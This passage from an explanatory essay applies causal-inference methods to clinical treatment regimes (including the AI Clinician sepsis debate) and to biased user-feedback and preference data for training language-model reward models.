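The team clips the ratios during training, which introduces bias here too. The theory also assumes that the answers people compare depend only on the prompt. If readers choose a model to suit their taste, like the reader who likes concise summaries, getting the reference model right doesn't help.

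### Who gives feedback

With feedback from a deployed product, developers also have to consider the probability that a user responds, which is different from the probability of receiving a treatment. In the prescription reminder example, the log records every patient's outcome, but it is still misleading because a nurse phoned some of them. Conversely, a company could assign replies at random and still get biased feedback if mainly annoyed users rate them.

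*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (2026) considers a product whose users rate few interactions and are more likely to rate when dissatisfied. It groups interactions by topic and weights each topic by its share of all interactions instead of its share of the ratings. Suppose 8,000 conversations are casual chat and 2,000 are about code. Users like 90% of the chat replies and 50% of the coding replies, but they rate 1% of the chat replies and 5% of the coding replies. Of the 180 ratings, 68% are positive. Weighting by topic gives the correct figure, 82%.

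This assumes that within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to leave one within each topic, the weighted figure would be 72%. More ratings wouldn't reveal the error, because the log doesn't record the satisfaction of users who left no rating.

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) trains reward models on ratings weighted by the inverse of the probability that a user would rate such a reply. In the example above, a rating of a chat reply would count as 100 and a rating of a coding reply as 20, which is the same correction as weighting by topic. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how language models handle harmful requests. These weights correct for who responds, but not for who chose the model or what anyone did after the reply.

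Weights of this kind require ratings that can be negative, but many signals, such as copying a reply, are only positive. A user who doesn't copy a reply may dislike it, or may like it and have no use for a copy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents ImplicitRM, a method for this case. Its propensity is the probability t that a user would act on a reply they liked. If r is the probability that the user likes the reply, the probability of a copy is r × t.

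ImplicitRM doesn't weight records by 1/t. It estimates how likely it is that the user liked each uncopied reply:

P(liked | not copied) = r(1 − t) / (1 − rt)

Suppose r is 0.8. For casual chat, which people rarely copy, t might be 0.2, and the probability that the user liked an uncopied reply is 76%. For a factual answer with t = 0.9, that probability is 29%. The method alternates between updating these probabilities and retraining the models of r and t.

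The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known preferences by simulating which replies users would act on. Its reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a simpler model that treated every uncopied reply as disliked. Ordinary inverse probability weighting explained 6%, 15% and 59%, hardly an improvement on the simpler model, because it also treated uncopied replies as disliked. A language model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards gave safe answers to 88% of the WildGuardMix prompts, compared with 77% for one trained with the simpler model's rewards.

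However, the proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are already correct, and the log gives only the product r × t. If 80% of users like a reply and 20% of those would copy it, its copy rate is 16%, the same as if 20% liked it and 80% of those would copy it. Unless something else separates r from t, neither can be identified. The simulation may have hidden this problem because it gave every liked reply the same chance of being copied, whereas that chance differs between the chat and factual answers that motivate the method.

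The same ambiguity affects the hearts that users gave Meta's chatbot for saying "bye". A high r or a high t would explain them equally well.

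## What do dynamic treatment regimes add, and whose values do they optimise?

G-computation and weighting both estimate how people would fare under a plan that somebody has already chosen. Doctors and developers more often want to find the best plan, which usually depends on how each case develops. A *dynamic treatment regime* is a rule that picks each next intervention from the history of the case so far. For K decisions it is a list of functions, d = (d₁, …, d_K), and each dₖ turns the history Hₖ into an action. The *value* of a regime is the average outcome if everyone's treatment followed it:

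V(d) = E[Y(d)]

There can be too many regimes for an analyst to estimate V for each one and keep the best. If a decision depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the patient, there are 1,024 possible histories and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for that decision alone.

### Solving the last decision first

Suppose doctors start depression patients on either a drug or therapy. Two months later they record who has responded, then either keep the treatment or change it. Coin tosses decide both steps, so there is no confounding. These made-up figures show how many patients are well after six months:

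| First treatment | Response at two months | Share of patients | Well if kept | Well if changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Yes | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Drug | No | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Therapy | Yes | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Therapy | No | 60% | 20% | 70% |

The drug looks like the better first treatment. More patients respond to it, and 54% of those who started on it are well at six months, compared with 51% for therapy. But coin tosses decided who switched, so half of the responders came off a treatment that was working and half of the others stayed on one that wasn't. Doctors who looked at each patient's response would keep the responders on their treatment and switch the others.

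Q-learning, the method that kept interruptions out of the warehouse robot's learned values, can also find the best regime here. With a fixed number of decisions, the analyst starts from the last one and works backwards. The value of each second action is

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂]

which is simply the percentages in the table. In each row, the better action is the one with the higher percentage. The analyst then replaces every patient's real outcome with a *pseudo-outcome*, the predicted outcome under the better second action:

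Ỹ = max Q₂(H₂, a₂), taking the largest value over all actions a₂

This is 80% for both groups of responders, 40% for those who didn't respond to the drug and 70% for those who didn't respond to therapy. Averaging the pseudo-outcomes gives the value of each first action:

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[Ỹ | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁]

Drug: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

Therapy: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 70% = 74%

The best regime starts with therapy, keeps it for people who respond and switches everyone else to another treatment. Under the best fixed plan, which starts with therapy and then switches everybody, only 58% of people would end up well. Starting with therapy is valuable mainly because people who don't respond to it do well on the next treatment. An analyst can't calculate that advantage without first specifying what the doctors will do next.

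With a real log, every step also needs the assumptions behind g-computation, including sequential exchangeability.

### What A-learning protects against

*A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) splits each Q-function into two parts. For a treatment that a patient either gets (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0), this is

Q(h, a) = m(h) + a · C(h)

The *treatment-free term* m(h) is how people with history h would do without the treatment, and the *contrast* C(h) is how much the treatment changes that. The best action is to treat whenever C(h) is positive, so the decision depends only on the contrast. Q-learning also has to model m(h), and an error in that model can distort the estimated contrast.

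*A-learning*, short for advantage learning, models the contrast and the propensities. Susan Murphy's version (2003) models how much worse each action is than the best one, and James Robins's version (2004) models each action's effect compared with a reference treatment.

Here is a made-up example with one decision. The treatment adds 5 points to everyone's health score, and doctors mostly give it to severe cases:

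| Condition | Treated | Average health if treated | Average health if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 of 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Severe | 80 of 100 | 45 | 40 |

An outcome model that leaves out severity would compare 53 for treated people with 72 for untreated people, and conclude that the treatment does harm. A-learning estimates the effect ψ by solving

Σ (A − e(X)) · (Y − m(X) − ψA) = 0

where e(X) is the propensity. Suppose the analyst knows the propensities, 20% and 80%, but has no idea how sick people fare and sets m(X) to zero. Treated people then have a weight of 0.8 if mild and 0.2 if severe, and untreated people have −0.2 and −0.8. The weighted health scores add up to 160 and the weighted treatments to 32, so ψ = 160 / 32 = 5, the correct answer. Within each condition the weights add up to zero, so any error in m(X) cancels out.

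For a sequence of decisions, A-learning also works backwards. It adds to each patient's recorded outcome the expected gain from giving them the best second treatment instead of the one they received. In the depression example, that gain is 50 percentage points for someone who didn't respond to therapy and stayed on it.

A-learning doesn't protect against a wrong model of the contrast between treatments or an unrecorded confounder. It also tends to be less precise than Q-learning when Q-learning's outcome model is right. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice between them as a trade-off between bias and variance.

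### Randomising more than once

A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART) randomly assigns people to treatments at each decision, often with different options for those who responded to earlier treatment and those who didn't. Randomisation guarantees sequential exchangeability, and positivity holds for every regime built from the options offered.

Schulte and colleagues illustrate both methods with STAR*D, an American trial that enrolled 4,041 people with depression. Everyone started on the antidepressant citalopram. People who didn't recover could switch to another treatment or add one, and the trial randomly assigned them among the options they were willing to accept. According to the trial's 2006 reports, 18% to 25% of the 727 people who switched to another drug recovered, depending on the drug. About 30% of the 565 who added a drug to citalopram recovered, whichever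 of the two available drugs they added. People who were still unwell could enter another random assignment, in which 12% to 25% recovered.

Adding a drug looks better than switching, but the comparison is confounded even though the trial was randomised, because participants largely chose between the two themselves. Those who had got some benefit from citalopram had a reason to keep it. Overriding participants' preferences would have removed the confounding, but fewer people would probably have joined.

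### The AI Clinician

Researchers who want to learn a regime for intensive care usually have only hospital records to learn from. The best-known attempt is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. The paper's system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

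The team trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston and ran the final test on 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients into 750 states using 48 recorded variables. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, although the test data recorded only deaths in hospital. The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward.

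Using importance sampling, they estimated the value of this policy in the test hospitals at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

A value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, or less after allowing for a small discount on later rewards. Among the test patients, 16.4% died in hospital. To reach that value, the policy would have to cut deaths by more than half in a disease for which, according to the paper, 10 to 15 years of new treatments had uniformly failed to lower mortality.

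### Why doing nothing scored so well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that, oddly, a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the original team had built.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

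A small example shows how the bias can arise. Suppose one of the 750 states contains 800 mild and 200 severe patients whom the recorded variables don't distinguish. Doctors can tell them apart and treat only the severe ones.

| Patients | Deaths in the records | Deaths if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 800 mild, untreated | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| 200 severe, treated | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
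| All | 160 (16%) | 200 (20%) |

Everyone in the state has the same estimated propensity, so the weighted estimate of the death rate without drugs is 10%, the same as the rate among the untreated. Giving no one drugs therefore looks better than the doctors' decisions, under which 16% die, even though it would cause 40 more deaths.

The reply therefore points to a problem with weighting, which should have corrected for the fact that healthier patients go untreated but evidently didn't. The AI Clinician makes different recommendations, so its bias could differ in size or direction, but that doesn't show it has none.

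Jeter and colleagues also object that importance sampling gives almost no weight to cases where the AI Clinician disagrees with the doctors. If a very sick patient in such a case dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly affects the AI Clinician's score. Komorowski and colleagues respond that these cases get little weight whichever side was right. That is true, but it leaves few cases for evaluating the policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do. Three of the seven authors had also worked on the AI Clinician.

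The four-hour steps can hide an emergency that treatment resolved, much as a safety driver's braking can hide an impending crash. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the record may show normal blood pressure and a dose of the drug. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that four-hour steps are coarse and describe them as a compromise with the available data.

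Other parts of the exchange are less informative. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version on 5,366 patients and show one case in which it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. The reply points out that this was a single case from a different model trained on different patients. It also reports that simulated patients under the doctors' policy died at almost exactly the real rate (22.47% against 22.5%), but this natural-course check reveals little about a policy that no doctor followed. Both teams agree that the system wasn't ready for use on patients.

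Simulations can show whether such evaluations are trustworthy, because the policy's true performance is known. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation in which Oberst and Sontag hid sepsis patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learner. They estimated the learned policy's performance from the data, by importance sampling and with a fitted model, but the estimates were too optimistic, and the policy did poorly when they ran it in the simulator. Another study, *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, found that learned sepsis policies could change significantly with the input variables, the length of the time steps, the reward or even the random seed.

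### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) study the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Their system learned a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, divided into one-hour steps. They tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

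The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After inverse probability weighting, patients whose care matched the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.91.

The team's own checks show that the association is fragile. An unrecorded confounder could explain all of it if it were linked to both following the rule and dying by a factor of about 1.46. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either might be that strong a confounder. The association was also no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because the benefit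 is larger than earlier trials would suggest. Those trials had a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported that a study of 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals found no benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. This appears to be the VASSPR trial, whose *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* describes randomising hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 or wait until 0.4. The trial didn't test the learned rule, which picks a different moment for each patient. But the rule differed from ordinary care mainly by starting vasopressin sooner and more often, so the result makes confounding a more likely explanation for the 0.81.

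### When the treatment is a piece of text

The actions a regime chooses can also be text. *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2025) considers a hypothetical psychiatrist and language model who take turns drafting advice, with the effect on the patient known only at the end. The model's edits may look effective in a log because the psychiatrist's drafts were good. The paper uses two-stage Q-learning to separate the effect of the edits from that of the drafts.

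Q-learning has to find the best action at each stage, but when the actions are texts, there are too many to try. The method therefore represents each text as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and trains a classifier to predict the outcome from it. It then changes the numbers in small steps that raise the prediction, and a language model turns the result back into words. In one case, the method changed "Avoid reaching out for social support" to "Consider reaching out for social support." The improved prediction from the last stage becomes the pseudo-outcome for the stage before.

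A separate classifier rated 57% of the new method's rewritten mental health messages as effective, compared with 23% for each of two existing rewriting methods. Three people who rated rewrites of negative Yelp reviews judged 45% of the new method's rewrites successful, compared with 41% and 26% for the existing methods and 78% for human-written rewrites.

These experiments test the rewriting more than the causal method. The real mental health messages weren't public, so the team had ChatGPT write substitutes, about half of them deliberately useless or harmful. The outcome was the number of effective messages in a sequence, not a measure of anyone's mood. The team also combined the messages at random, so there was no confounding to remove.

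Searching for the text with the highest prediction also tends to select texts whose predictions are too high. Suppose two texts are equally good and their predictions are independently wrong, each equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low. The higher prediction will be 2.5 points too high on average. With ten such texts, the highest will average almost 5 points too high, and a search through embeddings considers far more than ten.

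In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on interviews with simulated patients instead of logs. Another model scored each conversation against a clinical rubric, and the score was the reward. Psychiatrists then played patients in 60 matched pairs of interviews. Independent psychiatrists gave the trained model the higher score in 77% of the pairs. However, it typically took 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 before training, and people in distress might mind the length more than psychiatrists playing patients.

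### Who chose the outcome?

Each regime in this section is best only by the measure someone chose. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as normal blood pressure. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which treatments aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. Those trials are a good reason not to reward such measures for their own sake.

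But survival is an incomplete measure too, since a patient who recovers fully and one who dies on day 91 both score +100. The team also excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because decisions about them no longer aimed at survival. That makes sense for learning how to keep people alive, but it removes the cases in which somebody had decided that survival was no longer the goal.

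The vasopressin study combined deaths with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, using weights the researchers set. When they gave all five the same weight, the association with lower mortality was no longer significant.

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that the measure should be the patient's own *utility*, meaning how good each result would be for that person. Utilities differ, for instance in how much someone would mind the side effects of statins. Suppose drug A scores 70 for relieving symptoms and 40 for avoiding side effects, while drug B scores 50 and 70. If a patient gives relief a weight of w and side effects a weight of 1 − w, the utilities are

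Drug A: 70w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 30w

Drug B: 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w

Drug A is better for patients whose weight on relief, w, is above 0.6. If half the patients have w = 0.8 and half have w = 0.3, the average is 0.55, so a regime built for the average patient gives everyone drug B. The patients who care most about relief then get a score of 54 instead of the 64 they would get with drug A.

### Asking patients

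Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, estimate the weight w separately for each patient. They first work out the best treatment rule for every possible weight. Each patient then fills in a questionnaire, and a statistical model of the kind used to score exams turns the answers into a range of plausible weights. The rule picks the treatment that does best on average over that range. They illustrate the method with data from a trial of schizophrenia drugs.

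The method handles a single decision, and its results are only as good as the questionnaire. People may also answer differently once they have lived with a side effect, and it isn't obvious which answer a regime should follow.

### Inferring patients' values from doctors' choices

Most hospital records contain no such questionnaire. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, infer the weights from doctors' decisions, on the assumption that doctors are trying to do what is best for each patient and often succeed. In its simplest form, the model is

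P(doctor picks the treatment that is best under w | X) = σ(β · X)

The analyst looks for the w and β that make the recorded decisions most probable. The paper applies the method to data on bipolar depression.

Suppose doctors gave drug B to 80 of 100 similar patients, for whom drug B is better if w is below 0.6. The doctors could have been right 80% of the time, with w below 0.6, or right only 20% of the time, with w above it. Both explanations fit the data equally well, because behaviour alone cannot reveal anyone's values. Assuming that doctors are usually right rules out values above 0.6 but still allows anything from 0 to 0.6. To narrow this range, we need patients for whom the drugs work differently. If drug A is better for another group whenever w is above 0.4, and doctors mostly give them drug A, then w must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, provided it is the same for both groups.

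The AI Clinician paper describes most of the doctors' decisions its model learned from as suboptimal. If that is right, those decisions are a poor guide to what patients want. A learned regime would have little to improve if doctors' choices were already close to the best.

In the vasopressin records, doctors in the Pittsburgh hospital system typically started the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6, while those in the Californian hospitals typically started it at 0.14. The Pittsburgh patients needed more organ support, which may explain part of the gap. If timing matters a great deal, at least one group of doctors was probably far from optimal. The October 2026 results suggest that it hardly matters, in which case both groups could be near optimal, but their choices would contain almost no information about what patients value.

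*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tests doctors more directly, by checking how often critical care physicians chose the treatment that experts had rated best for a sepsis case. This measures agreement with other clinicians, who may share the physicians' habits and know no more about a particular patient's wishes. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) looks for the objective in clinical notes instead, but clinicians usually write those too.

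Even with excellent doctors, confounding in the outcomes can lead to wrong conclusions about values. Suppose drug A's true score for relief is 55, but an analyst estimates it at 70 because healthier patients tended to get it. Doctors who prescribe drug B then seem to be giving up 20 points of relief to avoid side effects, so the analyst concludes that w is below 0.6. They are actually giving up only 5 points, and their choice makes sense for any w below about 0.86.

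A hospital could test the assumption by giving some patients a questionnaire like Butler's and comparing the weights they state with those inferred from their doctors' decisions. If the two disagreed, the inferred weights might reflect the doctors' values, or nobody's if the doctors were just following local habit.

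## Where do the assumptions fail for AI training data?

G-computation, weighting and Q-learning all need consistency, exchangeability and positivity, and weighting also needs the propensities. Hospital records often don't meet these requirements, but doctors at least choose from a short list of treatments and give most of them to many patients. In a chatbot's log, the treatment is a piece of text that may occur only once, and the person who asked for it is often the one judging it.

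### Exchangeability: the person who asks also judges

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users include medical experts. The experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. Suppose one user in ten is an expert, but experts ask 90% of the questions about drug interactions. Suppose also that 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer a technical answer to a plain one. Then 74% of the logged preferences on these questions favor the technical answer. If a random sample of all users judged the same answers, only 26% would prefer the technical one.

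The 74% figure is correct as long as the same people keep asking. But a reward model trained on it will also favour jargon when a patient asks whether two new prescriptions are safe together.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that exchangeability depends on who scores the texts, not on what the texts contain. It holds when annotators get their prompts at random, but fails when people write their own, unless the log records whatever shaped both their prompts and their preferences.

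People who intervene also know things that the log omits. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) reproduces a clinical note about an 83-year-old man in intensive care. He was confused, resisted treatment and refused to keep his oxygen mask on, and the staff planned to ask his family about resuscitation. A doctor would probably take this into account, but the hospital's structured data cover his vital signs and laboratory results and none of these details. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI system's code might reject a change because of a conversation that the log doesn't include.

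Automated decisions are easier to deal with. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, discuss routers, programs that send each question to one of several language models. A larger model that gets the harder questions may look worse than it is, like the coding assistant that people save for hard problems. When the router uses only the prompt and the log contains the prompt, exchangeability holds by design. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for exchangeability in general.

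### Consistency: one label for many edits

A log may record only that a human edited a draft, which could mean moving a comma or rewriting the whole answer. Suppose a company picks drafts for editing at random, so there is no confounding. Editors rewrite a random 20% of the drafts they get and correct the spelling in the rest. Rewriting raises approval by 40 percentage points, and correcting the spelling doesn't change it. The estimated effect of "edited by a human" is 8 points, which is the effect of neither rewriting nor correcting the spelling. If the editors later have time to rewrite half of their drafts, the estimate for the same label will rise to 20 points.

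Adjusting for confounders cannot fix this, because consistency depends on how the analyst defines the intervention. Recording the type of edit would help, but two rewrites of the same draft may still have little in common.

Comparisons between two answers can have a similar problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people might systematically favour the answer on the left. The description "saw answers y and y′" would then cover two different interventions, one for each order. Most reward models assume that the order makes no difference.

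The recorded outcome may also differ from the one that matters. Frauen and colleagues consider a project where an AI judge favours long answers and there are no human labels to compare it with. Researchers then cannot tell from the data how a change to the system affects users, however many answers the judge scores.

### Interference: voters see earlier votes

Writing an outcome as Y(a) means assuming that no case influences another. This assumption can fail for the forum votes that developers use as preference data, because voters can see earlier votes and may be influenced by them.

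*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured the effect on a news site that works much like Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Positive manipulation made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, while users tended to correct negative manipulation (abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*).

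Suppose two answers to the same question would have ended with scores of 8 and 9. If a lucky early upvote raises the weaker answer's final score by 25%, it finishes with 10 and becomes the "preferred" answer in the training data. Unfair early downvotes don't balance this out, because later voters tend to undo them but add to unfair upvotes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this result path dependence.

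The experiment covered one site, and herding varied by topic, so the 25% figure may not apply to the forums in training data. But a developer who treats a score of 10 as ten independent opinions is probably overconfident about which answer people prefer.

### Propensities that nobody logged

When a language model wrote the answers in a log, each answer has an exact propensity. It depends on the model version, the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions) and the sampling settings, some of which are often missing from the log.

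One setting, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model would choose one word with probability 60% and another with probability 40%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are about 69% and 31%. If the answers were generated at 0.5 but an analyst assumes 1, the analyst will give the rarer word a weight of 2.5 instead of 3.25, which is too small by a factor of 1.3. For an answer with ten such words, the weight is too small by a factor of about 14. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely word, so the log has no answers containing the other word, and positivity fails too.

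Collecting more records doesn't remove this kind of error. In an analysis of DPO-style training, Xu and colleagues derive a limit on the error in the learned differences between answers' scores. One part of the limit shrinks as the data grow. The other is proportional to

β² · ‖π̂ / π − 1‖²

where π is the probability that the reference model gave to an answer, π̂ is the developer's estimate of it, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The number of records doesn't appear in this part.

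A developer who still has the old model and its exact inputs could rerun it to recover the missing probabilities. Jin and Syrgkanis also rely on replaying models on stored inputs to compare them. Their proof assumes that the log contains everything that affected the model's output, and that the user's identity makes no further difference. They restrict the proof to single replies because the second assumption generally fails in longer conversations. A chatbot that remembers its users would also violate that assumption unless the log included those memories.

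### Positivity: rules that always fire

Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about medication doses. After 10,000 refusals, a developer may know that 30% of users gave a thumbs-up, but the log contains no information about how they would have rated an answer. A filter that deletes every reply containing a certain word leaves the same kind of gap, and so does a router that sends every hard question to the larger model. The router's log satisfies exchangeability but contains no hard questions that the smaller model answered.

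Positivity is difficult to satisfy with text even without such rules. Strictly, the assumption requires every pair of answers to have some chance of appearing with every prompt. A language model may give almost any text a tiny probability, but a log contains only a minute fraction of the possible combinations. Often only one person has scored a given pair, so there is no group of identical cases to average over.

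Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap in the features of texts instead of their exact words. They assume that a prompt x and an answer y affect a person's score only through two sets of features. The prompt features z₀ might include the topic or the type of task, and the answer features z might include accuracy, length and tone. They call this assumption *latent sufficiency*:

R(x, y) = R(z₀, z)

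*Latent positivity* requires every combination of prompt features and features of the two answers to have some chance of occurring:

0 < P(Z₀ = z₀, Z = z, Z′ = z′) < 1

Let L be 1 if a person prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. If consistency and exchangeability also hold, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | z₀, z, z′]

A developer can then predict the choice between two answers that nobody has seen, using people's choices between answers with the same features.

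Prompt features can affect which answer people prefer, even though they are the same for both answers. They would cancel out if they only added a constant to both scores. But the value of conciseness, for example, depends on the task, because people usually want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

Latent positivity can fail too. Questions about work tend to get formal answers, and complete answers are rarely short. If every answer about work were formal, a developer couldn't learn from the log whether people asking about work would like an informal one. The developer also has to learn the features from the data, and a reward model may learn one that only correlates with the real cause, like the "Happy Monday!" greeting.

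### What happens as two features become entangled

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of low overlap on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as

0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following

and used it to decide which answer in each pair should win. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two features. The reward models learned from the texts and the winners, without seeing the scores.

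One test used new pairs with the same correlation as the training data. The other used shifted pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar pairs and 6.7 points on shifted pairs, so a developer who tested only on similar pairs might not worry. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data are closest to the third row.

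Only pairs in which the features disagree show which feature matters more. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the share of such pairs at correlation ρ is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 50% at a correlation of 0 and only 14% at 0.9. The shifted pairs are also harder in themselves, since each answer is better in one respect. Even without any correlation, the models did 4.8 points worse on them, about half of the 9.8-point gap at 0.9.

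### When the prompt gives away the aim

Their second experiment uses the Anthropic data on which Le and colleagues tested Causal DPO. In that data, the annotator's aim (helpfulness or harmlessness) influenced the prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of aim and prompt, such as how someone who wanted helpfulness would judge answers to a prompt designed to provoke harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to make six training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's aim.

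They compared three reward models, all of which received the annotator's aim. The base model took it as another input. The multihead model learned one representation of the text and had a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model had the same design, but its training penalised representations from which a second network could predict the aim. The penalty was meant to stop the model from relying on the type of prompt.

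Here is how they did on mismatched cases, in which the prompt had been written for the other aim:

| Prompts matching the aim in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When prompts always matched the aim, all three models scored below 55%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The same models scored 64% to 68% on matched cases, so the failure would not have shown up in ordinary testing.

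The adversarial model benefited most from a little overlap. Mismatching 10% of the training pairs raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half its gain from full randomisation, while the base model gained only 1 point. Without any mismatched pairs, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the others.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish a near-violation of positivity, which is a statistical problem, from a complete violation, which is a problem of identification. At a 90% match, more data of the same kind would include more mismatched pairs, and a model could eventually learn from them, but at 100% no amount of such data would include any. The first experiment, at a correlation of 0.9, was also a near-violation, but it kept the size of the training set fixed, so it doesn't show how much data would be enough.

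The task is likely to be harder in real products than in this test. The experiment gave the models each annotator's aim, whereas users rarely state theirs. The synthetic labels may also differ from the ones people would have chosen.

### Why recording more makes overlap worse

Telling the models each annotator's aim dealt with the confounder, but left no overlap when aim and prompt always matched. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this conflict is general. Recording more about each case usually makes exchangeability more plausible, because fewer confounders remain hidden, but it also makes the intervention easier to predict, which pushes propensities towards 0 or 1.

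Suppose half of all cases get an intervention. A log records independent yes-or-no facts, and each fact is true for 55% of the cases that get the intervention and 45% of the others. Any one of them reveals little, but together they reveal almost everything:

| Facts recorded | Accuracy of the best guess about the intervention | Cases with a propensity between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% |
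| 25 | 69% | 93% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Many estimators need *strict overlap*, meaning that every propensity lies between some number η and 1 − η. D'Amour and colleagues prove that, under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the intervention with accuracy above 1 − η. Developers can use this limit to check their data by testing how accurately a classifier predicts the system's action from the logged context. If it is right 98% of the time, some propensities must be at most 2% or at least 98%.

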